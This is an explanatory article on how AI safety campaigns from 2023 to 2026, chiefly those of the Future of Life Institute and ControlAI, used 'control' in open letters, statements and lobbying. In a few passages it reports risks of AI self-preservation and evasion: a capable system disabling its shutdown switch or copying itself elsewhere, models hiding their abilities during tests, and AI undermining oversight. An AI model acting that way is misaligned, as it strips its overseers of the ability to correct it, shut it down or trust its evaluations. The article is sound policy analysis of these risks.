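# Control as a Slogan in AI Safety Campaigns, 2023–2026

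## What are these campaigns, and what do they mean by control?

Between 2023 and 2026, several advocacy groups campaigned for governments to halt, ban or tightly limit the most advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them argued that companies are building machines that nobody may be able to control, and that people should stay in charge. The campaigns borrowed the word "control" from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Writers in that field have discussed a "control problem" for more than a decade. Campaigners use the word in several different ways in their open letters, draft laws and slogans.

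The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found, works largely through open letters. Fortune (2023) counted it among the most vocal organisations calling for AI regulation. The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that does research and advocacy. ControlAI, which has a British and an American arm, drafts bills and lobbies lawmakers, according to its *About Us* page. PauseAI is a volunteer protest movement that wants to halt the training of the most powerful models. These groups agree on much, but not all of their demands are the same.

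### Four terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program already beats every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in drafting contracts, designing drugs and running a company. Campaigners define the threshold differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, its 2025 call for a ban, concerns systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". ControlAI's page *Fighting to keep humanity in control* sets the threshold at "systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined". On a natural reading, ControlAI's threshold is higher, because a machine could beat any single person at everything and still fall short of what eight billion people manage together. A ban with ControlAI's wording might therefore allow a system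 that the institute's wording would prohibit.

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) illustrates failure with Amelia Bedelia, a housekeeper in a children's book who is told to dust the furniture and spreads dust all over it. She follows her instructions literally but doesn't do what her employers wanted. Programmers face the same problem when they specify a goal for a machine. They also have to decide whose goal it should be, since developers, users and the wider public may want different things.

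A system is controllable if people can direct it, correct it and shut it down, even when it is very capable. A driving school's car is controllable because the instructor can see the road and the speedometer and has a second brake pedal. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets two similar conditions. The system must show its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

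Lawmakers have worked with the same idea. The EU's AI Act has a clause on stop buttons for high-risk systems, and a California bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown before training their largest models. Druzin and colleagues doubt that such switches would work on a superintelligence. A machine cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, if it is switched off, so a capable enough system might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere before anyone used it.

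Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain it. A toy drone that drops its radio link is in an "out of control state" by the ISO/IEC definition because it can no longer receive instructions, but this is not loss of control in the sense used here, since the owner can pick it up when the battery runs down. A garden plant that escapes into a country's rivers is a better comparison, because nobody directs its spread and removing all of it would be too expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, applies nearly the same test, requiring that getting control back be "either extremely costly or impossible".

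Other official texts define loss of control more broadly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not specify whether they could regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a range of definitions and finds no common one.

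Experts also disagree about how likely any of this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually stop exercising control.

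### Controllable but not aligned, and the reverse

Amelia Bedelia is misaligned but quite controllable, because she will stop if her employers tell her to. A parent and baby show the reverse, since the parent acts for the baby's good but the baby has no control over the parent. A commenter in the forum thread *Help clear something up for me* gives this second example, with either a baby or a pet, as a main reason people in the field came to speak of alignment instead of control.

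Druzin and colleagues rank superintelligent systems by whether they are aligned and whether people can control them. A misaligned system that nobody can control is the worst outcome in their ranking. A misaligned but controllable system is second worst, since people could correct it when it misbehaved. They rank a system that nobody controls but that acts for human welfare above both, although they concede that it would strip humankind of much of its agency. They treat alignment as the failsafe if control fails.

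A supporter of the control campaigns could fairly reverse the ranking, because people who can stop an AI system can repair it if it turns out to be bad. If they can't stop it, then even under a benevolent system they have to hope that its makers got it right the first time and that it stays right.

Not everyone accepts that a system can be aligned but uncontrollable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats a perfectly aligned system as controllable by definition, whereas a misaligned one may or may not be, depending on the safety measures around it. The dispute is mostly about the word "aligned". In that paper it means pursuing what the developers intend, and developers presumably intend to keep an off switch. Druzin and colleagues have human welfare in mind when they describe the uncontrolled system, and a machine could serve human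 welfare while overruling everybody. Even under the narrower meaning, a model faithful to its developer will refuse some of what users ask, so the developer's control can work against them.

Academic usage does little to clarify what the campaigns mean by control. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records two senses of "control problem". The narrow one is how humans can stay in control of a superintelligent system, and the wide one, which others call value alignment, is how to make sure that AI turns out well by human standards. "AI control" is also the name of a young technical research field that studies how to keep possibly misaligned systems from doing harm, but the campaign slogans do not refer to it.

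### The two texts of 2023

The later campaigns start from two short documents that appeared about ten weeks apart. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, demanded that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If that failed, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time on shared safety rules strict enough to make complying systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

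The Future of Life Institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune reported on it on 29 March. The institute also advertised the names of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's website, but no pause followed.

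The letter refers to control in three places, each time about something different, and does not use the word "extinction". It describes the competition between laboratories as an "out-of-control race". It says the digital minds they are building are ones that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The last and largest in a series of questions about propaganda, jobs and machines that might replace people is about the future of society: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

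The link between losing control of machines and losing control of civilisation is less obvious than the letter suggests. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers who warn of losing control rarely define it. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, losing control of an AI system is separate from losing the ability to shape the world, and writers often imply that one leads to the other without showing how. People could also lose a good deal of control through AI far below superintelligence, because it disrupts things they rely on. Chin and colleagues also mention critics' blunter objection that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it.

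The other document, Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to place that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention control. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, dated 30 May 2023, lists among the signatories Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

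The center wanted to help experts voice such worries and see how many others shared them. Its one-sentence May statement contained no policy, deadline or request to anyone in particular. That probably helps explain how the executives whom the March letter had told to stop training could sign it. The Center for AI Safety later wrote that its statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, while the institute's letter was meant to call for a specific policy on a clear time frame.

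### From 2023 to late 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter. |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement. |
| September 2023 | Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeats the wording of the extinction statement at the UN General Assembly. |
| 25 October 2023 | The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice call for three US policies on present and future harms from AI. |
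| February 2024 | ControlAI issues a statement for a ban on deepfakes. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, join the Future of Life Institute in a letter on existential threats, "ungoverned AI" among them. |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes the bill with the shutdown requirement. |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute launches the Statement on Superintelligence, which its own list of letters dates to 22 September. |
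| 24 March 2026 | The Pro-Human AI Declaration appears, with the demand that AI serve people instead of replacing them. |
| July 2026 | Chin and colleagues criticise the missing definition of control. |
| October 2026 | *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats alignment as sufficient for control. |

### Three uses of the word

Campaigners use "control" to describe the danger, to set a condition for building AI, and to say who should make decisions about it. A single slogan can have more than one of these meanings, but each requires different evidence and a different reply.

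The phrase "loss of control of our civilization" describes a danger, as does ControlAI's warning that humanity "risks losing control over its future". Both are forecasts, so a sceptic can answer them with evidence about what AI systems can do and how well people can monitor them. They are also broader than a warning of extinction, because people could lose control and survive at the margins of a world run by machines. ControlAI usually links the two ideas, presenting uncontrolled superintelligence as the cause and extinction as a possible result.

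A campaign can also make control a condition for building AI, which is different from forecasting danger. The pause letter sets a condition of this kind without using the word control. It says developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks "manageable". By 2025 the Future of Life Institute had made control explicit, calling for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be built "safely and controllably". Anyone who uses control in this way should explain what would meet the condition and who would judge, whereas someone who only forecasts danger doesn't have to explain either. A person can also believe the forecast and reject the condition because they think nobody could ever meet it.

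The claim about who should decide is political. Directly after its question about civilisation, the pause letter says that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The 2025 statement makes a matching demand for "strong public buy-in". No engineering result could satisfy these demands. A superintelligence that obeyed every instruction from the chief executive of the company that built it would be controllable by the ISO/IEC test, since that specification "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". Someone who objects to rule by unelected technologists might still consider it the worst machine imaginable. Chin and colleagues make the general point that control is always relative to somebody, so the same situation can leave one group in control and another without it.

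ControlAI's motto would keep "humanity" in control, but humanity is hard to treat as a controller by that standard because it has no single will and can't itself operate a switch. The motto works well enough as a warning about machines and as a protest against the few companies that build them, but it includes no condition under which anyone may go ahead with building them.

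## How did ControlAI build a campaign around the word?

ControlAI began work in October 2023, in the weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, was also at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, at the time. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a policy paper aimed at the summit, lists both affiliations for him.

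The two organisations stayed close. A year later, as Wood (2024) reports in *The Narrow Path*, Miotti shared a webinar panel with Conjecture's chief operating officer, Chris Scammell. They discussed two documents, *The Compendium*, of which Scammell was a main author, and *A Narrow Path*, of which Miotti was a main author. ControlAI's *Our Campaign* recommends *The Compendium* to readers who want to learn about the danger and *A Narrow Path* for a possible solution.

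ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit that can lobby without the limits placed on American charities and does not have to publish its donors. In a summary of its results up to January 2026, ControlAI (2026) reports a team of fewer than 15 people. It calls its budget small compared with the scale of the problem, but does not give the amount or name any funders.

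### Against the companies' own rules

ControlAI first targeted the "responsible scaling policy", under which an AI company tests its models for dangerous abilities as it makes them larger and promises safeguards if the tests find any. Anthropic had published one, and the British government had put the idea on the summit's agenda.

Miotti and Wasil objected mainly to the burden of proof. A company could carry on until somebody showed that its model was dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must first show that their products are safe. The company also set its own acceptable level of risk, and could drop the policy if it thought a competitor was behaving worse. The tests could only detect dangers that somebody had thought to look for. Detecting a danger might not help much either, because Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know which safeguards would control the most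 advanced systems.

A defender of the policies could answer that the stricter rule amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove the safety of a machine that doesn't exist yet. Miotti and Wasil would probably not have objected to a ban, since they wanted governments to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT. The one exception would be an international laboratory called MAGIC, where researchers would study how to control very powerful AI and could build it once they had good evidence that it was safe. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting AI development in an emergency, and regulators would practise using it in drills.

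The paper's title therefore has two meanings. Scientists would learn to control the machines, and governments would take control of the technology from the companies. The stated purpose of both was to prevent extinction, a word in the paper's subtitle.

ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims that the campaign "reversed" the endorsement of scaling policies and kept them out of the summit's communiqué, and that the prime minister declined to use the term when asked. It offers no evidence that ControlAI caused any of this, and other groups were also pressing the government. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) was running its own billboards against scaling in London, though it described ControlAI's effort as bigger, and PauseAI was about to protest at Bletchley Park.

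The same page overstates a risk estimate by saying that the major laboratories are "admitting" a 10–25% chance that advanced AI wipes out humanity. In Miotti and Wasil's paper, that figure is one executive's estimate, Dario Amodei's, of the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which people could survive. The page also dates the campaign to November and December, after the summit had opened. An older ControlAI page says October, which must be right.

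In late 2023, EU negotiators were considering whether to exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, from the AI Act. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* objected that the most powerful systems would escape regulation while small firms that built on them carried the liability. It also said that developers could not predict what their own foundation models would be able to do, a complaint that became central to ControlAI's later plan. The exemption failed, and ControlAI lists this as its own achievement.

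### Deepfakes

ControlAI campaigned for a ban on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. It defines deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos that people have not consented to and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) exempts satire, memes and parody.

*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) sets out the policy argument that a law punishing only the people who make deepfakes will fail, because billions of people can make them. Only a few companies build the models or rent out the computers, so the paper proposes making these companies liable for negligence if they take no reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes. It compares this with the rule that manufacturers must design GPS chips to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons.

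The paper hardly discusses human control over machines. It mentions that victims of sexual deepfakes describe losing control over how others portray their bodies. It also compares two ways of supplying a model. OpenAI kept its image generator on its own servers and could cut off a user who abused it, but anybody could download DeepFaceLab's tools, and its developers could then neither monitor their use nor take them back. The second case resembles loss of control as safety researchers use the term, because the spread is irreversible, but differs in that the software does exactly what its user wants.

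ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 British legislators backed the ban and that ControlAI "spearheaded" a global coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. Future of Life Institute's *The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes* instead reports that the institute launched the campaign in February 2024 and that ControlAI was one of the supporters, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women.

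The deepfake campaign gave ControlAI contacts in parliament. At least 22 of the legislators who supported the deepfake ban, including Lord Browne of Ladyton, Baroness Kidron and the MPs Dawn Butler and Ben Lake, also appear on ControlAI's later list of British supporters of its position on superintelligence. ControlAI does not say that it took up deepfakes to gain these contacts, and a person can sincerely oppose both deepfakes and superintelligence.

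### One motto for everything

ControlAI's *Superintelligence Campaign* dates from June 2024. By the autumn, the organisation's website had grouped its old and new campaigns under the motto "Fighting to keep humanity in control". London Futurists' podcast episode *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* asks what humanity was to control and reads out the website's answer: deepfakes, scaling, foundation models and AI.

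| Period | Campaign | What ControlAI wanted to control | Who would do the controlling |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Against responsible scaling policies | The growth of the largest models | Governments and an international body |
| November–December 2023 | Against the EU exemption | Companies that sell foundation models | EU regulators |
| December 2023–June 2024 | For a deepfake ban | Makers of deepfakes and the firms that supply their tools | Courts, through criminal law and liability |
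| June 2024 onwards | Against superintelligence | The machines themselves, and whether anyone builds them | "Humanity", through its governments |

The first three campaigns use "control" as in "gun control", which means rules about who may make, sell and own guns. In the superintelligence campaign, ControlAI adds a second meaning, the ability to make a machine obey. The campaign's central sentence, "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us", is about the risk that such an AI would not obey anybody.

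The motto can cover both deepfakes and superintelligence because a government that lets companies do as they like has given up some control over the technology, whatever the technology does. But the two problems need different evidence. Police reports can show that deepfakes do harm, but they aren't evidence about whether a superintelligence would follow orders. So someone who joined ControlAI because of deepfakes had not yet heard the argument for the campaign that followed.

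ControlAI does not use the word to reject AI altogether. An archived copy of its campaigns page, Longterm Wiki's *Our Campaigns*, says that advanced AI would be among the greatest opportunities for collective progress if it were "under our control".

### *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI made its fullest case for control in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), a plan it announced on 7 October 2024. The plan takes the risk of extinction as given and discusses what response would deal with it for at least 20 years.

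ControlAI bases its argument on engineering, where high-risk projects must be predictable and controllable to be safe. The builders of a dam can calculate the pressure on the wall before they let the water in, and they have gates to lower the level if the calculation was wrong. The makers of advanced AI cannot say in advance what a larger model will be able to do, and nobody has a method for controlling something much more intelligent than people. ControlAI concludes that, by the same standard, nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

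*A Narrow Path* derives three phases from this. In the first, Safety, countries pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control, so that no one builds superintelligence for 20 years. The second, Stability, adds international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states and attempts to cheat. In the third, Flourishing, scientists use the time to work out how to measure intelligence and how to design AI that is safe from the start. The final aim is "transformative AI under human control", so the plan is a long postponement rather than a permanent ban.

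The measures in the first phase follow from the two preconditions. One measure is a ban on AIs improving other AIs. If a model designs its successor, the developers have even less idea what the successor will be able to do, and the process may run too fast for them to step in. Miotti explained this rule in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, which also covers the dangers of "unbounded" AI, roughly systems whose limits nobody can establish in advance. He and the interviewer also discuss cybersecurity at AI companies and the monitoring of training runs, since a rule about what companies may train is hard to enforce if nobody can see what they are training.

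The engineering premise is open to doubt, because engineers and doctors have often made things safe by trial and error, without being able to predict much at the start. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes. ControlAI's best answer is that people can learn from a bad drug or aircraft because it kills a limited number of them, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. That answer depends on the risk of extinction, which the plan assumes. A reader who considers extinction very unlikely has no strong reason to accept the dam builder's standard for AI.

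People who hope to align a superintelligence object to the campaign for a different reason. They might accept a machine that is benevolent but uncontrolled, which Druzin and colleagues prefer to one that is controllable but misaligned. *A Narrow Path* rules out such a machine, because it says a good future "requires us to be in control of that which we create".

In June 2025 the research organisation Apart Research hosted an event at which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. One entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, concluded that even its own improved recommendations would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer highlighted its points that models might hide their abilities during tests and that countries had little incentive to join the treaty. The first is a problem for a plan built on prediction, because regulators would have to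 rely on those tests.

### What the lawmakers put their names to

ControlAI asks parliamentarians to support a much shorter text, its *Campaign Statement*. The British version has four sentences, none of which contains the word "control".

The first sentence states that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its wording closely follows the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Two signatories of that statement, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, won Nobel Prizes in 2024, so the campaign could list Nobel Prize winners first. An MP can sign this sentence without believing that AI could kill everyone, because it only reports what these people said.

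The second sentence praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, for its benefits to growth and public services. This praise reassures a government that wants an AI industry and sets up a contrast.

The third is the only claim about superintelligence that the signatories make in their own voice: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It doesn't define superintelligence or explain how the harm would come about. ControlAI's explanation is that nobody could control such a system. Without that explanation, an MP who fears that a hostile state will build superintelligence first can sign as comfortably as one who fears the system itself.

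In the last sentence, the signatories ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour made in its 2024 manifesto. This is a modest request from an organisation that says it aims to prevent superintelligence from being built at all, since a government could fulfil it by passing binding rules on testing and reporting.

The Canadian statement goes further, calling on Canada to negotiate an international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It describes this regime as "trust but verify", a phrase from Cold War arms control. It sets no condition for lifting the prohibition, so it leaves out the third phase of *A Narrow Path*.

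It also defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Escaping oversight comes close to loss of control, although the phrase leaves open whether people could regain control of the system. This would cause trouble as a legal definition because it identifies superintelligence by the harm it can do rather than by its capability. A company could argue that its system, however capable, cannot escape and is therefore allowed, and regulators might have no way to settle this before the system existed. ControlAI evidently still likes the wording, because one of its British supporters has put the same words into an amendment to a cybersecurity bill.

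The Canadian text describes the experts' warning less precisely than the British one. It says they warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", but the 2023 statement named the two together as priorities and did not say that the risks were equal.

Three experts' endorsements appear below the Canadian statement, and all three speak of control, giving the reason that the statement omits. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, says that the companies admit they don't know how to control what they are building. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, says that nobody knows how to keep control of AI vastly more capable than people, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal objects to going ahead without a concrete plan for doing so.

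ControlAI uses the word "control" freely with its own followers. Its newsletter, which had over 121,000 subscribers in the Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy, has the motto "Working to keep humanity in control", and its online community page invites people to join the fight to keep humanity in control. Apart from the organisation's name, the word appears only once in the 2026 summary of results, in an appeal to donors and partners. According to that summary, ControlAI speaks to lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words".

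### The Direct Institutional Plan

In March 2025 ControlAI launched the Direct Institutional Plan to take its case directly to lawmakers. ControlAI describes the method as meeting everyone relevant in the democratic process, informing them, and asking them to act, "systematically and repeatedly".

In Britain, ControlAI's staff first wrote to every lawmaker, including those who had never shown interest in AI. When a lawmaker agreed to meet, the staff explained the extinction risk and the measures they wanted. They then asked for public support, which meant letting ControlAI show the lawmaker's name and photograph beside the statement. About half of the lawmakers they briefed agreed. That is a high rate for an unfamiliar cause, but lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the subject than the rest, and the British statement they supported was mild.

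ControlAI goes back to supporters with larger requests. It encourages them to speak publicly and looks for someone to introduce the bill it drafted with parliamentary lawyers and presented to the prime minister's office. Its earlier campaign against deepfakes worked in much the same way. The *Campaign Statement* offered MPs a choice of lending their name, proposing a ready-made amendment or sponsoring a whole bill. The campaign also used similar rhetoric, describing most AI-generated media as harmless and calling for a ban only on deepfakes.

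ControlAI's website helps citizens put pressure on lawmakers. It finds a visitor's representative and helps write the message, which in Canada is supposed to take a minute or two. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used these tools to send over 160,000 messages. ControlAI also worked with journalists and video makers so that lawmakers would come across the subject in more than one place.

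ControlAI's campaign rests on the theory that governments have not acted because most politicians have never heard the case. Once enough of them have, ControlAI expects their countries to pass national bans and then form a coalition that enforces a treaty with inspections and sanctions, as states do to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. ControlAI offers some support for the first step, since the lawmakers it met often knew nothing of the risk beforehand and left as supporters. The later steps are harder because a minister who understands the danger may still refuse to hold back their own country's companies while other countries carry on, and a briefing cannot remove that worry. ControlAI is therefore trying to persuade many countries at once, and by March 2026 it had one employee in Canada and one in Germany briefing lawmakers.

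## What would "safely and controllably" require before a ban is lifted?

ControlAI asked Canadian parliamentarians to support a prohibition on superintelligence but gave no condition for ending it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". The statement makes no other demands, and a short preamble defines superintelligence and gives the reasons for worrying about it.

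Both conditions must hold before any government lifts the ban, so either scientists or the public could keep it in place alone. Meeting both conditions doesn't end the ban automatically, because "not lifted before" sets only the earliest point at which a government could lift it.

### What each condition adds

The first condition requires both safety and controllability. It therefore excludes a superintelligence that designs a plague on the orders of the dictator who owns it, and the benevolent but uncontrolled machine in Druzin and colleagues' ranking.

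The word "will" makes the condition stricter than it looks, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company racing its competitors would follow it. To agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, they would also need confidence in the companies and their regulators, and computer scientists have no special expertise in either.

Supporters of the statement also differ on how much safety is enough. Several commented in the institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. Yoshua Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use", a standard that ordinary tools such as kitchen knives do not meet. Stuart Russell asks for "adequate safety measures".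 Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council, wants developers and their funders to know that the technology cannot escape human control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, would accept a very low but nonzero risk. Even with the same evidence, these four could disagree by decades about when to lift the ban.

The statement does not specify who would judge whether there is scientific consensus. A government could poll researchers, ask its national academy, or turn to the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*, which currently finds experts divided about the risk of losing control. "Broad" presumably means that a few dissenters could not block a decision. The choice of whom to count would matter a great deal, because many of the people who know the largest models best work for companies that want to build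 superintelligence.

The second condition gives the public a veto even over a superintelligence that scientists consider safe. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 although many engineers thought them safe, and voters could likewise refuse superintelligence. They might have good reason to, because several harms in the preamble, such as people becoming economically obsolete or losing their freedom and dignity, could come from a machine that works exactly as its owner intends.

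The statement doesn't name anyone to judge public buy-in either. A poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could give different answers, and it is unclear whether one country's voters could end a worldwide ban. Companies would also try to win people over. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory, recalling talk at OpenAI of the need to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so that people would let the company build it. The institute released a US poll alongside the statement to show that buy-in was lacking, but the statement doesn't define how much support would count as strong.

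Extinction appears only in the preamble, where it comes last in a list of concerns, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, lost control and national security. The institute presents these as concerns that the companies' plans have raised, so a person can sign without sharing all of them. A trade unionist worried about jobs can support the same ban as a scientist worried about extinction. Listing several concerns also makes the demand harder to refute, because showing that extinction was very unlikely would address only one of the reasons for it.

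It has a drawback, though, because extinction is the harm that most plainly justifies a worldwide prohibition. If the worst outcome were mass unemployment, governments could try taxes and retraining first. Russell, at least, seems to regard extinction as the main argument, since he defends the proposal in the launch release by pointing out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction.

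### Who signed

The signatories include people who rarely agree about politics. Among them are Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the end of October 2025, also mentions seven former members of Congress from both parties.

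The scientists who signed include Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Hardin's release puts the number of Nobel laureates at the launch at five, and the newsletter puts it at eight. The religious signatories include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am and Kate Bush also signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, whose names appeared in many of the headlines.

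Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but their bosses mostly did not. Gizmodo noted that the institute had included comments from five prominent people who did not sign: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 extinction statement and Musk the pause letter, but the new statement would ban a product that several of them are trying to build.

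The list is good evidence that worry about superintelligence crosses party lines, but weaker evidence about the first condition. An actor's signature has no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and the scientists' signatures can't show a consensus because nobody counted the scientists who declined to sign.

The published totals conflict. The first came from news reports, including those by The Daily Beast and the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA. The institute and its allies issued others as the number rose.

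| When | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | More than 2,000 | The Daily Beast |
| 22 October 2025, evening | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute, social media post |
| The same week | More than 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| Soon after the launch | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
| Late October 2025 | Over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| End of October 2025 | "Almost 65,000" in the text, "over 65,000" in the headline | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
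| Undated | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, the statement's website |
| Undated, no earlier than March 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |

Most of these figures are consistent with a fast-rising count. The last two are harder to reconcile, because the higher is nearly twice the lower. The lower figure includes 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the online campaign group Ekō. The institute may have updated only one of the pages, or it may count differently on each. It checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and takes extra steps to confirm some of the names.

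### What the press made of "controllable"

Hardin's release sums up the demand as a ban until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable". Nolan (2025) used the same phrase in the Fortune article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, under a headline about technology that "could surpass human control". In a Fox clip that the institute shared, a speaker said "'Controllable' is the key word there" and explained that the technology could get out of control and its makers could do nothing about it. This explains loss of control reasonably well for a television audience, without having to explain alignment.

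Other outlets dropped the word or changed the demand. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely" and quoted the part about control only later. A ban on deployment would still let a company build a superintelligence in its laboratory, which the statement would forbid. The Daily Beast led with "potential human extinction", the last item in the institute's list. A Change.org petition, *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, said the experts had called for an "immediate global ban" and left both conditions out of its summary of the demand.

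### Objections

Much of the argument about the statement took place on X, and Mowshowitz collected it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently worked in the Trump White House, thought the statement silly and counterproductive. He argued that it was pleasant to sign only because it left out how anyone would implement it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people often need to find out that others share their goal before they can work on a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, gave the example of child labour, arguing that reformers were right to want a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

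Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The cases also differ because the reformers did not propose to allow child labour again once experts agreed that it was safe, so they never had to explain what such an agreement would look like. The exit conditions make up most of the superintelligence statement. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a demand never to build superintelligence, and that "until proven safe" was the part that worried him. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the authors added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

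The scope of the ban is also vague. Hardin's release lowers the preamble's threshold from essentially all cognitive tasks to "most cognitive tasks", which a system could reach years earlier, while Nolan describes AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. One of Mowshowitz's commenters, who had signed the statement, wanted the ban to start at artificial general intelligence, because a machine that matched people might need only more hardware to surpass them. Mowshowitz reads the statement as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. Under that reading, someone would have to estimate the chance before each large training run.

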